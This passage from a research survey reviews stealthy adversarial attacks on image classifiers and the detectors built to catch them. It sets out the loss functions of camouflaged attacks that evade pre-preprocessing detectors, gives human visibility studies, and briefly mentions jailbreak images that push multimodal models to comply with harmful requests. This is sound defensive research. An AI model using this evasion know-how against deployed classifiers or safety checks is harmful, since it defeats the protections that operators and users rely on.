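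On images from a second dataset, the detector was 99.9 percent accurate when Kim and colleagues used attack images to set the thresholds, and 99.8 percent accurate when they used only benign images.

*On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (2023) compares checks on the frequency spectrum with checks on the pixels. The frequency checks did best against attackers who had not adapted to the detector, but an adaptive attack evaded them. The pixel checks withstood adaptive attacks.

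### Hiding an attack instead of a picture

An image-scaling attack has to make a picture of a sheep become a picture of a wolf when it is resized, and Decamouflage detects that large change. *CAA* (Zou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a subtler **camouflaged adversarial attack** (CAA), which uses resizing and JPEG compression. The picture looks like the same sheep before and after preprocessing, but only the processed version fools the classifier.

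CAA adds two perturbations. The attack perturbation *a* misleads the classifier and lies mostly in the low frequencies. The camouflage perturbation *c* counteracts *a*'s effect on the network's features and lies mostly in the high frequencies, which resizing and compression tend to remove.

In the earlier two-by-two example, averaging the block erased the checkerboard and kept the uniform change. If the camouflage c resembles the checkerboard and a resembles the uniform change, shrinking the image removes c and keeps a.

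The camouflage works because the network also reacts to fine detail. It does not cancel the attack in the pixels, since no checkerboard can undo a uniform change. Zou and colleagues describe it as an adversarial attack in reverse, which turns a wrong label back into the correct one.

Their objective has two levels. Write P for the preprocessing, f_t for the target model, f_d for the model that does the label check, and L for the distance between a model's output and the correct label y. The attack looks for

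the c that minimises L(f_d(x + a + c), y),

where a maximises L(f_t(P(x + a + c)), y) and ‖a + c‖ ≤ ε.

The first line requires the correct label before preprocessing, and the second requires a wrong label after it. The attacker cannot access either model, so they use a single surrogate in place of both.

The problem is hard to solve directly because each perturbation depends on the other. Zou and colleagues tried to find both at once, but the results were poor. They therefore learn the perturbation *a* first and then search for a *c* that suits it, which only approximates the two-level objective.

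### The generator stage

In the first stage, a neural network called a generator learns to produce the attack perturbation G(x) for any picture x. Zou and colleagues first extract the picture's own fine detail by subtracting a blurred copy, h = x − blur(x). They then build

r = clip(x + h + G(x)),

where clip keeps every value within ε of the original. If a pixel is 120 and its blurred value is 110, h is 10. If the generator adds 9, the total is 139, and a budget of 16 cuts it to 136.

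The attacker doesn't know exactly how the target will resize or compress the picture, so some of the camouflage may survive and weaken the attack. Training deliberately makes the generator's task harder by adding h, the picture's own detail, as a stand-in for this leftover camouflage, which doesn't exist yet at this stage. Training also varies the preprocessing, with JPEG quality from 20 to 80 and picture sizes from 400 to 500 pixels.

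The generator learns to maximise

CE(f_s(P(r)) − f_s(h), y),

where CE is the cross-entropy loss and f_s gives the surrogate's logits. The loss is high when the surrogate scores the correct label much lower for the processed picture than for the fine detail alone. Replacing the ordinary cross-entropy with this version raised the average success rate by 2.4 points. Zou and colleagues also remove noise from each picture before the generator receives it, which pushes more of the perturbation into the low frequencies.

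### The camouflage stage

The second stage starts from r and searches for the camouflage in 100 steps. The result is x′ = clip(r + c). With φ for the features at one intermediate layer of the surrogate, the search combines three losses:

- The *benign-similarity loss*, −cos(φ(x′), φ(x)), is lowest when the features of the camouflaged image point in the same direction as those of the original.
- The *adversarial-distance loss*, ‖φ(P(x′)) − φ(P(r))‖₁, is lowest when preprocessing gives the camouflaged image the same features as the attack image without camouflage.
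- The *triplet loss*, ½ · [‖φ(x′) − φ(x)‖² + max(α − ‖φ(x′) − φ(r)‖, 0)²], pulls the unprocessed image's features towards the original and away from r.

The margin α is 0.2. If the camouflaged image is 0.1 away from the original and 0.05 away from r, the triplet loss is ½ · (0.01 + 0.0225), or about 0.016. Once the image is at least 0.2 away from r, the second term is zero and the loss depends only on the image's distance from the original.

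The search minimises the adversarial-distance loss plus 150 times the sum of the benign-similarity and triplet losses. Giving the adversarial-distance loss more weight made the attack succeed more often but exposed more of the images before preprocessing.

Performance fell by more than 20 percent when Zou and colleagues optimized for a wrong label after preprocessing instead of for particular features. The attack and the camouflage separate into different frequencies because preprocessing has to preserve the attack and remove the camouflage, even though the losses contain no frequency term.

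### Success and camouflage

Zou and colleagues tested CAA and 14 other attacks, using four surrogates and 22 target models. They used 1,000 ImageNet pictures, one from each class, which almost all the models classified correctly. The perturbation budget was 16/255. The pictures were normally 448 by 448 pixels, and preprocessing included both shrinking and JPEG compression at quality 50. The main results are for two surrogates, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-201. Where the table gives two figures, there is one for each of these surrogates.

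| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Average success on robust models, after preprocessing (ResNet-50) | 96.3% |
| Correct label before preprocessing, nine ordinary models | 69.4% and 63.0% |
| Correct label before preprocessing, three adversarially trained models | more than 84% |
| Evasion of one detector, before preprocessing | 84.3% and 83.6% |

The 96.3 percent figure is 13.5 points above the best competing result. But Zou and colleagues use the word "robust" loosely. Only four of the eight models they list as robust had adversarial training, and the others include Inception v3, a standard classifier.

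The separate rates do not show how often the same image both passes a check and fools a model. Averaged over the models, at least about 80 percent of the images must have evaded the detector and then fooled a robust model. A label check is harder to pass. With an ordinary network as the checker, the share of images that first received the correct label and then fooled a robust model could be anywhere from 59 to 69 percent.

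When the label check used the surrogate, more than 97 percent of the images received the correct label. The camouflage transfers only partly to ordinary models, where the rate fell to between 63 and 69 percent. Adversarially trained models gave the correct label more often, which Zou and colleagues attribute to these models' general resistance to perturbations. Some of that 84 percent may therefore have little to do with the camouflage.

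With only the generator stage and no camouflage, the attack succeeded 92.8 percent of the time, but only 7.2 percent of the images received the correct label before preprocessing. With 10 steps of camouflage instead of 100, the success rate was only slightly lower, at 91.6 percent, and the share of images that received the correct label, and so would pass a label check, rose to 37.2 percent.

CAA remained effective with nearest-neighbour, bilinear, bicubic and area scaling, and with three kinds of JPEG compression. Area scaling is a good defence against the image-scaling attack, but because it averages pixels, it also effectively removes CAA's camouflage. Cropping, padding, sharpening or filtering the image beforehand left CAA's success rate above 89 percent.

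Zou and colleagues also sent 100 images from each of seven attacks to three commercial image services, and CAA fooled the services most often. They counted an attack as successful if the correct label was missing from the service's top five. They did not establish whether any service runs a detector, so the results are evidence about how well the attacks transfer, not about whether they avoid detection.

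### How strong the evasion evidence is

All the evasion rates come from tests against one learned detector, by Vacanti and Van Looveren, which compares the classifier's output for an image with its output for a rebuilt copy. Zou and colleagues don't include the false positive rate among the measures they define, so it is hard to tell how strict the detector was.

The CAA paper reports an evasion rate of 89.2 percent, "about 4 times higher than all baselines". The rates for the two surrogates are a little lower, at 84.3 and 83.6 percent, and the comparison is wrong for at least one baseline. TIM, an older attack, evaded the same detector 50.2 and 45.2 percent of the time, so even at 89.2 percent CAA would evade it less than twice as often as TIM. That is still a large improvement, but TIM achieved its rates without any camouflage.

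Zou and colleagues name *Feature Squeezing* as an example of a detector that CAA should get past, but they used its bit-depth reduction only as a defence that cleans the image. The full detector might do unusually well against CAA, because it rejects pictures whose predictions change after median smoothing, which probably removes some of the camouflage. This is a prediction, since nobody has reported that experiment for CAA.

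The comparison with Decamouflage is also weak evidence. Zou and colleagues describe that detector as having two checks, filtering and spectrum, and show one CAA image that passes both. They leave out the rescaling check, which was the most accurate of the three in tests by Kim and colleagues. A CAA image would probably pass that check too, because Decamouflage is designed to detect a second picture and a CAA image does not contain one. The average mean squared difference for benign images is 219, which corresponds to a typical difference of about 15 per pixel value. A perturbation of at most 16 should raise the typical difference to no more than about 31, or a mean squared difference of roughly 950, well below the threshold of 1,715.

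CAA is also not especially hard to see by the usual scores. Its peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) was about 24.6 decibels, compared with about 30 for attacks built for invisibility. PSNR is

10 · log₁₀(255² / mean squared change),

so 24.6 decibels corresponds to a typical change of about 15 out of 255, and 30 decibels to about 8. With a budget of 16, the first figure means that CAA changes nearly every value by almost as much as it is allowed to.

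Changes of that size could provide ample evidence to a detector that examines the pixels rather than the network's response. Liu and colleagues' steganalysis detector recognised much smaller changes, though only after training on the attack that made them. A detector that examines the frequency spectrum might also catch CAA, since its camouflaged images contained more high-frequency information than the originals. Zou and colleagues, who reported that difference, tested neither kind of detector in their main experiments.

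CAA also has a version without the final clipping, which lets the camouflage exceed the budget. This version passed label checks more often than the standard one but fooled the commercial services less often, possibly because preprocessing did not remove all of the stronger camouflage.

### Where the detector sits

CAA relies on the detector examining the image before preprocessing. The main experiments don't test a detector placed after preprocessing, so its effect has to be inferred from how the attack works.

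A detector placed after preprocessing would receive the same image as the classifier. Preprocessing would have removed most of the camouflage, and the adversarial-distance loss makes the processed image resemble the attack image without camouflage. CAA's evasion rate should therefore fall to about that of an ordinary attack with mostly low-frequency changes.

That rate might still be high. TIM smooths its gradient with a 15-by-15-pixel Gaussian kernel, so its changes are probably mostly low-frequency too, and it evaded the detector about half the time. Moving the detector would remove CAA's special advantage, but the detector might still miss the images.

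Many label checks may already come after a resizing step. Zou and colleagues chose resizing as a trigger because neural networks usually need a fixed input size, but a network that checks labels usually needs one too. Their formula applies the label-check model directly to the unprocessed picture. Some networks can process a 448-by-448-pixel picture, but a defender with an ordinary 224-pixel model would normally shrink it first, so the check would run on the adversarial version. The same would happen if a website recompressed each upload before passing it to the detector.

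CAA requires images to be screened before they are resized, an order that is more plausible for training data. Zou and colleagues describe an attacker who posts camouflaged images online, where other people collect them. A curator might screen the full-size files and leave the resizing to the training software months later. However, the main experiments measure attacks on finished models, not the damage to a model trained on such images.

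CAA also fails if the target neither resizes nor compresses the image, because the camouflage then stays in place. As Zou and colleagues acknowledge, the attacker can preprocess the image first and submit the result, but that is an ordinary adversarial example with no camouflage to hide it from the detector.

A defender could also keep both versions and compare the labels the classifier gives them. This applies the rescaling check of Decamouflage to labels instead of pixels. It seems well suited to detecting CAA, because a successful CAA image gets the correct label before preprocessing and a wrong one afterwards. The check requires a second run of the classifier and would raise some false alarms, since heavy compression can also change the label of a benign image. To pass it, an attacker would need both versions to get the same wrong label. The full-size image would then be adversarial before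 preprocessing, and a label check on it could catch the attack.

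## Measured visibility, survival of compression and transfer

Most papers on stealthy attacks use different quality scores and baseline attacks, so their results are hard to compare. A few studies run many attacks through the same tests, and some of these include human viewers.

### What people notice

*Hide and Seek* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022) tested 20 published attacks on six datasets, ranging from small traffic signs to ImageNet photographs. Ten make adversarial examples, with a default budget of 8/255 where the attack needs one. The other ten are backdoor attacks, many of which add a visible trigger. The team collected 1,526 questionnaire responses, containing 30,369 judgements, from computer science students. The team had first tried paid online workers, but in about half of their answers, those workers said two identical images were different.

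Each questionnaire used one of three tasks: comparing an image with its original, judging a single image after seeing three unaltered ones from the same dataset, or judging a single image with nothing to compare it to.

| Task | Altered images noticed | Unaltered images wrongly flagged | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side by side | 75.9% | 5.2% | 70.7 points |
| With reference images | 62.2% | 12.5% | 49.7 points |
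| Image alone | 67.9% | 23.7% | 44.2 points |

Participants with no reference images caught more altered images than those with three, but they also flagged nearly twice as many unaltered ones. Liu, Li and colleagues take the first result as evidence against the common claim that adversarial images go unnoticed by people who don't know the dataset. However, the participants without references seem to have been more suspicious rather than better at telling altered images from unaltered ones.

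The false alarm rate varied widely by dataset. Participants who saw images on their own flagged 48.8 percent of the unaltered pictures from MNIST-M, which places digits on colourful backgrounds. For ImageNet photographs, the rate stayed below 5.5 percent in all three tasks.

The attacks also differed widely:

- **Noise over the whole image**, the usual result of attacks such as PGD, gave away 62.0 percent of adversarial examples side by side and 49.4 percent with reference images.
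- **Patches** stamped on the picture by backdoor attacks were the easiest to spot, at 92.7 and 89.0 percent.
- **A colour filter** like those on Instagram, also a backdoor trigger, stood out 98.6 percent of the time next to the original, but only 33 to 39 percent of the time without it.

In side-by-side comparisons, people were least likely to notice the Carlini-Wagner attack and WaNet, a backdoor attack that slightly warps the picture. They noticed each less than 30 percent of the time. The filtered image looks natural but could never pass for the original.

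Noise was harder to see in detailed ImageNet photographs than in images of digits on a plain background. Some of that difference may come from how the questionnaire displayed the images. It shrank ImageNet photographs to 200 by 200 pixels, which can average out fine noise, and enlarged the small images fourfold, which makes noise easier to see.

Liu, Li and colleagues conclude that a change of 8/255 across the whole image is too strong to go unnoticed. Many transfer attacks allow changes twice that large.

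### Which scores agree with people

The same study calculated 24 measures of image similarity or quality and compared them with the human results. The table gives rank correlations across all the attacks, with the signs removed. A value of 1 means the measure ranks the attacks in the same order as people do, and 0 means the two rankings are unrelated.

| Measure | Side by side | With reference images | Image alone |
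|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR | 0.82 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| L2 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.45 |
| LPIPS | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| SSIM | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| L-infinity | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.38 |

With only 23 attack settings to rank, small differences between the measures mean little, but the drop from left to right is much clearer. All five measures compare an image with its original, so it makes sense that they predict people's judgements best when people can also see the original.

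The scores work better within one family of attacks. For attacks that spread noise over the whole image, the correlation with reference images was 0.81 for LPIPS and 0.80 for PSNR, but only 0.05 for L-infinity. Many of these attacks had the same L-infinity budget, so their scores on that norm hardly differed.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues, in *Stealthiness Assessment of Adversarial Perturbation*, trained a model to predict human scores directly. They made 10,586 adversarial examples from 400 photographs, using 12 attacks on Inception v3. Sixty people took part in the rating, and 15 of them rated each example beside its original photograph.

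Ordinary image-quality scales treat all invisible changes as equal, so they are little help in comparing attacks that are hard to see. The new scale has two parts. If observers noticed a difference within five seconds, they gave it a score below 80 according to how annoying it was. If not, they opened a grey map of the differences and amplified it step by step. A change that became visible at 5 times its real strength scored 80, one that needed 20 times scored 95, and one that stayed invisible even at 20 times scored 100. All scores were divided by 100.

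The upper part of this scale measures how strong the perturbation is rather than what people see in the picture. This probably favours simple measures of its size, such as PSNR.

The model, A2SM, extracts features from both images with two networks, one suited to local detail and one to the whole scene. It then gives each patch of the image a stealthiness score sᵢ and a weight aᵢ, and calculates

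score = Σᵢ aᵢsᵢ / Σᵢ aᵢ.

The weights depend on where the perturbation is strong and which parts of the original matter most. If one patch scores 0.9 with a weight of 1 and another scores 0.3 with a weight of 3, the weighted average is 0.45, below the plain average of 0.6. A conspicuous flaw in an important area therefore counts for more than a clean background.

This table compares A2SM with other measures on images held back from training. AHIQ is an earlier model for measuring image quality, and TID2013 is a dataset of ordinary distortions such as blur.

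| Measure | Linear correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| A2SM | 0.984 | 0.978 |
| AHIQ, retrained on adversarial examples | 0.976 | 0.972 |
| PSNR | 0.879 | 0.885 |
| A2SM, trained on TID2013 instead | 0.873 | 0.875 |
| SSIM | 0.748 | 0.827 |
| L2 | 0.741 | 0.885 |
| AHIQ, not retrained | 0.453 | 0.457 |
| L-infinity | 0.292 | 0.657 |

A2SM clearly beats PSNR and SSIM, but the training data seem to matter more than the design. The older AHIQ does almost as well after retraining, while A2SM does no better than PSNR when trained on ordinary distortions. The test images came from the same 12 attacks as the training images, so the table doesn't show how well A2SM would perform on a new kind of attack.

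PSNR is a decent guide on average but can get individual comparisons wrong. In one pair, a fast gradient sign image had a higher PSNR than an image from a generator-based attack (28.35 against 27.36 decibels), but people gave it a lower score (0.33 against 0.58).

Like LPIPS, A2SM is a risky score for an attacker to optimise, because it is also vulnerable to adversarial examples. When Liu, Zhou and colleagues added another perturbation of 0.005 to images that A2SM had already scored, the scores rose by 0.09 to 0.20 on average, although the images looked no better. They recommend using A2SM only to judge finished images.

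### ECLIPSE and its three tests

Panebianco and colleagues argue that a real-world attack needs images that survive compression, avoid automatic detection and escape human notice. Their attack, **ECLIPSE**, aims to balance all three. They assume that the attacker can see the target's confidence scores but not its internals.

ECLIPSE uses hill climbing, trying a change and keeping it only if the result improves. To make a classifier label a cat as a dog, ECLIPSE changes a sample of pixel values one at a time and records how much the classifier's confidence in "dog" rises or falls. This gives a rough gradient, but only at the sampled positions.

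The attack then blurs the gradient estimates, not the picture. With a common 3-by-3 blur, a single estimate of 16 surrounded by zeros becomes 4 in the centre, 2 on each side and 1 at each corner. Neighbouring pixels therefore change together, producing soft spots that JPEG compression is less likely to remove than isolated dots.

A saliency mask limits where ECLIPSE takes its samples. The attacker runs a surrogate model on the picture and maps the areas that most influence the surrogate's answer. As the search continues, the mask narrows to the most influential of these. The search stops once the target's confidence in "dog" exceeds 0.5.

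The table compares ECLIPSE with three other attacks that use confidence scores. An image counted as surviving compression if it lost less than 0.05 of its confidence. The AUC is for a classifier trained on frequency spectra, and the last column gives the share of survey answers that rated the images as unaltered or only slightly altered.

| Attack | Survived JPEG | Median confidence lost | Spectral AUC | Little or no visible change |
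|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECLIPSE | 18.67% | 0.15 | 0.50 | 62.55% |
| Square Attack | 15.33% | 0.50 | 0.96 | 8.94% |
| SimBA | 2.00% | 0.50 | 0.63 | 27.23% |
| SimBA-DCT | 1.33% | 0.50 | 0.73 | 82.34% |

ECLIPSE is the only one of the four attacks that does fairly well with both the detector and the survey. Its lead in surviving compression is less certain. With 150 images per attack, 18.67 percent is 28 images and 15.33 percent is 23, and a gap of five images could easily be chance.

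According to the paper's conclusion, ECLIPSE succeeds after compression in 89 percent of cases, but that figure is the share of images that lost less than 0.3 of their confidence. Since the attack stops when confidence is just above 0.5, an image could stay within that limit and still no longer fool the classifier. Continuing the attack to a higher confidence might help more images survive compression, though it would need more queries and perhaps a more visible change.

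The survey of 127 people also used a smaller perturbation budget (0.05) than the compression and detection tests (0.1). The perturbations in ECLIPSE images would probably be easier to see at the larger budget, so the experiment did not show that the same image passes all three tests.

Survey participants who had never heard of adversarial examples gave every kind of image, including unaltered ones, a higher score for visible alteration. But the attacks ranked in the same order for people with and without a scientific background.

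Panebianco and colleagues also removed the blur and the mask in turn:

| Version | Survived JPEG | Spectral AUC | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full attack | 18.67% | 0.50 | 8,125 |
| Without blur | 0.67% | 0.68 | 12,870 |
| Without saliency mask | 16.00% | 0.71 | 9,880 |

Nearly all of the resistance to compression comes from the blur, but more than half of the participants in a second survey found the images with blur more visible than those without it. The mask mainly helps against the detector, and most people saw no difference without it.

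All these results come from one target model, a ResNet152V2, and one pair of classes. An AUC of 0.50 shows only that this detector, a simple classifier trained on few adversarial images, did no better than chance.

### The trace left by queries

A stateful detector can catch a query-based attack before it has produced a finished image, because it records recent queries and flags users who send many nearly identical pictures. ECLIPSE sends a median of 8,125 queries per image, which gives such a detector plenty of evidence. Panebianco and colleagues note that newer attack methods can evade stateful detectors, but a sudden rise in traffic may still attract attention, and the queries cost money.

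The evasion figures for ECLIPSE do not include this risk, because they measure how well the finished image evades a detector that has no information about how the attacker made it. The Saliency Attack has a similar weakness, since it also needed far more queries than the Square Attack.

### Visibility and transfer

Transfer attacks avoid this problem by crafting the image entirely on a surrogate model and sending only the finished image to the target. *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared 23 of these attacks against 11 defences on ImageNet. It grouped the attacks by whether they stabilise the gradient, vary the input, disrupt internal features, modify the surrogate or train a generator.

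At the same L-infinity budget, almost all the attacks scored worse than plain PGD on five measures of visibility. Zhao and colleagues infer that stealth may conflict with transfer, and that attacks with the same budget are not equally hard to see. A user study supported the second point, because image quality differed greatly between attacks with the same budget.

Dai and colleagues object that comparing attacks at one budget favours those that fail more often. Their own results at 16/255 show that even the comparison at equal budgets is less clear than it seems. NIQE measures how natural an image looks without comparing it to the original. Lower is better for both scores.

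| Attack | Success rate | LPIPS | NIQE |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 32.0% | 0.155 | 8.29 |
| MI-FGSM | 42.9% | 0.289 | 13.08 |
| MDCSMEF | 81.2% | 0.214 | 7.08 |
| OPS | 96.1% | 0.293 | 6.75 |

PGD images are closest to the originals by LPIPS, but the two strongest attacks score as more natural than PGD on NIQE. MDCSMEF succeeds nearly twice as often as MI-FGSM and scores better on both metrics. Attacks that transfer better do not always change the image more visibly, even when the budget is fixed.

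Dai and colleagues also compared attacks at equal success, with a vision transformer as the surrogate. At a success rate of about 63 percent, three attacks designed for stealth had LPIPS scores of 0.156, 0.162 and 0.320, while OPS with Dai and colleagues' ST adjustment scored 0.042. Starting with a strong attack and reducing its budget seems to work better than adding stealth to a weaker one.

An attacker may find it hard to use this advantage, because choosing the smallest budget that still works requires knowing the success rate on the target, and a transfer attacker often can't measure that without sending queries. A cautious attacker would choose a larger budget than necessary and accept a more visible image. Dai and colleagues also relied entirely on scores, and they name human studies as the natural next step.

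Zhao and colleagues found another trace that people would probably overlook. Visual features alone were enough to separate images made by different attacks, so a defender might be able to identify the attack. They didn't test whether a detector could use those features to reject the images, and none of their 11 defences is a detector that accepts or rejects images.

Their results also show that newer attacks don't necessarily transfer better. DI, an early attack that randomly resizes and pads the image during the search, transferred better than all the later attacks of its type when each was allowed the same number of image copies. Some attacks transferred less well when run for more steps. DiffPure, a diffusion purifier that had seemed strong against attackers with full knowledge of the model, was vulnerable to transfer attacks within the perturbation budget it was supposed to withstand.

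### Surviving unknown changes

*Robust Adversarial Attacks Against Unknown Disturbances via Inverse Gradient Sample* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents IGSA, an attack meant to produce adversarial examples that survive changes the attacker has not anticipated. An older approach, expectation over transformation (EOT), applies random changes during the search and looks for a perturbation that works on average. Random sampling may miss the changes that would most damage the adversarial example, so IGSA searches for those.

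Each round has two steps. IGSA first draws 20 samples of random noise nⱼ and shifts each in the direction that most weakens the attack:

nⱼ′ = nⱼ + μ · sign(∇ CE(x + d + nⱼ, t)).

CE is the classification loss for the target label t, the gradient is with respect to the noise, and μ sets the size of the shift. IGSA then adjusts the perturbation d to lower the average loss over the 20 shifted samples. For example, if brightening a pixel would undo the attack, the first step brightens it and the second adjusts d to make the attack work anyway.

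The table shows how often targeted attacks on a ResNet-34 still worked after each disturbance. The attacks had a budget of 16/255, and the combined disturbance included resizing, rotation and a shift in perspective.

| Attack | Blur | JPEG, quality 50 | Rotation by 10° | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 77.1% | 87.5% | 16.7% | 0% |
| PGD with EOT | 91.7% | 100% | 40.3% | 22.9% |
| IGSA | 97.2% | 100% | 75.0% | 50.8% |

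IGSA's advantage is largest for rotation and the combined change. For JPEG there was no room for improvement. On a vision transformer, IGSA's lead over EOT for the combined change shrank to 0.3 percentage points (27.0 against 26.7 percent). The ResNet results may also be based on few images, since most of the rival attacks' rates are multiples of 1/48.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues estimate that EOT would need about 350 million times as many samples to come as close as IGSA does to the most damaging disturbance. The estimate assumes that the loss has a simple bowl-like shape nearby and that IGSA reduces the expected distance to that disturbance by only 0.01 percent. With n random samples in m dimensions, this distance shrinks as n^(−1/m). An image of 256 by 256 pixels has m = 196,608, so even a 0.01 percent reduction takes about 350 million times as many random samples. The estimate therefore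 reflects the inefficiency of random sampling more than the performance of IGSA. Their experiment is more convincing. Under strong noise, IGSA succeeded over 80 percent of the time with 5 samples, while EOT reached about 60 percent with 50.

IGSA also transfers well, though not always better than other attacks. With Inception v3 as the surrogate, it fooled ResNet-34 in 83.0 percent of cases, against 86.0 percent for an earlier attack called ILPD. Adding IGSA to DI raised the success rate from 78.0 to 91.0 percent.

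The evidence for stealth is much weaker. On CIFAR-10, IGSA's images had energy scores close to those of benign images, while images from other attacks scored lower. The energy score is computed from the classifier's logits and rises when the largest logits rise. An image that makes the classifier very confident in a wrong label could therefore score well without otherwise resembling a natural image. The main experiments include no human viewers, and the ImageNet perturbation budget is twice the level that people often noticed in *Hide and Seek*.

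### Which trade-offs recur

Greater visibility is the most consistent drawback of attacks that must survive processing or fool an unfamiliar model. They usually need larger perturbations, as Carlini and Wagner found when they moved examples between MNIST networks. FRA-Attack lost most of its success at smaller perturbation budgets, and CAA resisted preprocessing by making changes close to the limit. These attacks work in very different ways, so the need for larger perturbations probably isn't specific to one method. Better search methods can reduce the perturbation needed, as the comparison at equal success shows.

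Hiding from people conflicts with hiding from detectors only in some comparisons. The conflict appears between SimBA and SimBA-DCT, but the Square Attack did badly at hiding from both people and detectors, and the Saliency Attack beat the Square Attack on a visual score and against two detectors. Making the perturbation smaller often helps it avoid both kinds of detection. A conflict is more likely when two attacks make changes of similar size and differ mainly in where they put them.

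Less visible changes don't always require more queries. ECLIPSE and the Saliency Attack both made less visible changes than the Square Attack but used more queries, while SimBA-DCT needed relatively few and its images looked the cleanest in the survey that included it.

Survival rates under JPEG compression depend so much on the set-up that comparing them across papers is almost meaningless. In one set of experiments, images made with plain PGD kept their target label after compression 31.3 percent of the time on ResNet-34 and 2.1 percent on VGG19. ECLIPSE's 18.67 percent can't be ranked against either figure because it uses a stricter definition of survival and an attack that stops as soon as it succeeds.

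## Newer detectors and the limits of detection

The older detectors detected PGD well but often missed very slight perturbations and attacks absent from their training data. Some newer detectors measure more properties of each image, or compare it with what a diffusion model has learned about natural images. Others test many images together, which can reveal traces too weak to find in a single image.

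### Fifty-one image statistics

*FeatureLens* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reduces each picture to 51 numbers and uses a small classifier with 1,000 to 30,000 parameters to detect adversarial images. Nine of the numbers describe the Fourier spectrum, including the share of energy in the low, middle and high bands. Another 39 describe the strength and direction of brightness changes between neighbouring pixels, and two describe edges and texture. The last is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of how far the picture lies from a reference set of benign images. The detector needs no access to the model it protects.

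Yang and colleagues used 3,000 adversarial and 3,000 benign images for each of four sources: the fast gradient sign method, PGD, the Carlini-Wagner attack and DAmageNet, a ready-made set of adversarial images based on ImageNet. When they trained and tested on the same source, their best classifier was at least 99.5 percent accurate. These are some of its results when the sources differed:

| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy | AUC |
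|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | Carlini-Wagner | 91.6% | 0.998 |
| PGD | DAmageNet | 91.9% | 0.997 |
| Carlini-Wagner | PGD | 99.4% | 0.999 |
| Carlini-Wagner | DAmageNet | 89.8% | 0.993 |

The AUC hardly falls, so the detector still ranks nearly all adversarial images above benign ones. But the threshold it learned from one attack is wrong for another. If all the errors in the first row were misses, the detector would have missed about 17 percent of the Carlini-Wagner images. Yang and colleagues give no results at a fixed false positive rate, so it is unclear how many of the errors were misses rather than false alarms.

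The near-perfect result for Carlini-Wagner is surprising, because Harder and colleagues' simplest spectral detector had an AUC of only 0.56 for that attack on CIFAR-10. Larger images give more reliable statistics, and 51 features hold more information than a spectrum alone. Still, a detector of this kind could also learn to recognise differences in how the two sets of images were resized or saved, so both sets need identical processing.

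Yang and colleagues also offer a proof that benign and adversarial images are linearly separable in their feature space. The proof draws a boundary halfway between the features of one image and those of its altered version, which is possible for any two different points. It does not show that a single boundary works for all images.

All four sources are standard, and the main experiments include no attack designed to evade the detector or to look natural. IFAP would be an informative test because it copies the spectral shape of the photograph, and the classifier relied most on the share of energy at middle frequencies and on how evenly the energy was spread. An attacker who knew the 51 formulas could also add them to the attack's loss.

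A set of "jailbreak" pictures, altered to make a model that accepts images and text comply with harmful requests, came closest to a new kind of attack. Detection accuracy was 94.8 percent at a budget of 64/255 but 86.8 percent at 16/255, so smaller changes were harder to detect here too.

### Using a diffusion model as a reference

A diffusion model learns which pictures are likely by learning to remove noise. Its *score*, written ∇ log p(x), is the direction in which to change the pixels to make the picture more likely. Suppose the natural values of one pixel follow a normal distribution with a mean of 100 and a variance of 400. The score at value x is then (100 − x)/400, which is −0.025 at 110 and −0.1 at 140. Both scores are negative because the value must decrease to get closer to the mean, and the score's size grows with the distance from the mean.

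In *Detecting Adversarial Data by Probing Multiple Perturbations Using Expected Perturbation Score*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that rejecting images with large scores is an unreliable way to detect adversarial ones. The method relies on the tendency of perturbations to make an image less likely. Most adversarial images had larger scores than benign ones at the same noise level, but the two groups overlapped, and the result depended heavily on the level chosen. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) also reports that the size of a single score is too sensitive to the noise level to separate the two groups completely.

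Their detector, **EPS-AD**, therefore adds different amounts of noise to the picture and averages the scores:

S(x) = average over t of ∇ log pₜ(xₜ),

where xₜ is the picture after t steps of added noise and pₜ describes natural images with that much noise. On ImageNet, t goes up to 50 out of 1,000 steps, so the picture stays recognisable. EPS-AD then uses MMD to compare S(x) with the average scores of a set of benign images x₁ to xₙ. With a Gaussian kernel, the only part of the MMD that varies from one picture to the next is

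(1/n) · Σᵢ exp(−‖S(xᵢ) − S(x)‖² / 2σ²),

and a low value means the picture is suspicious. This is essentially the kernel density of Feinman and colleagues, with diffusion scores in place of the classifier's features.

Zhang and colleagues tested 12 attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, mostly at a budget of 4/255, with 500 benign and 500 adversarial images per test. In their main comparison, their method had an AUC of at least 0.999 for every attack. Averaging over noise levels explains only part of this result. For BIM on ImageNet, the AUC was 0.72 using the size of a single score, 0.92 using the size of the averaged score, and 1.00 using the full method, which also includes the averaged score's direction.

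These results are not reported at a fixed false positive rate, and none of the attacks targets the detector itself. The two attacks that Zhang and colleagues call adaptive, AutoAttack and the Minimum-Margin attack, adapt to the classifier but are not designed to lower the detector's score. The researchers also ran the Carlini-Wagner attack at fixed budgets, so it probably made larger changes than the original version, which looks for the smallest perturbation.

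### When the attack also uses a generator

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Adversarial Data using Perturbation Forgery*, tested EPS-AD on attacks that use image generators to make more natural-looking changes. They compared it with their own detector, PFD. The table shows the AUC on a subset of ImageNet:

| Attack | Basis | EPS-AD | PFD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | Gradient steps | 0.999 | 0.991 |
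| CDA | Generator network | 0.967 | 0.988 |
| M3D | Generator network | 0.727 | 0.936 |
| DiffAttack | Diffusion model | 0.470 | 0.922 |
| Diff-PGD | Diffusion model | 0.151 | 0.922 |

An AUC of 0.151 means EPS-AD usually scored the Diff-PGD images as more natural than real photographs. This makes sense because one diffusion model helped make the images and another was used to score them. Feature-space attacks overshot in the same way against the Mahalanobis detector, so a two-sided test might catch many of the Diff-PGD images.

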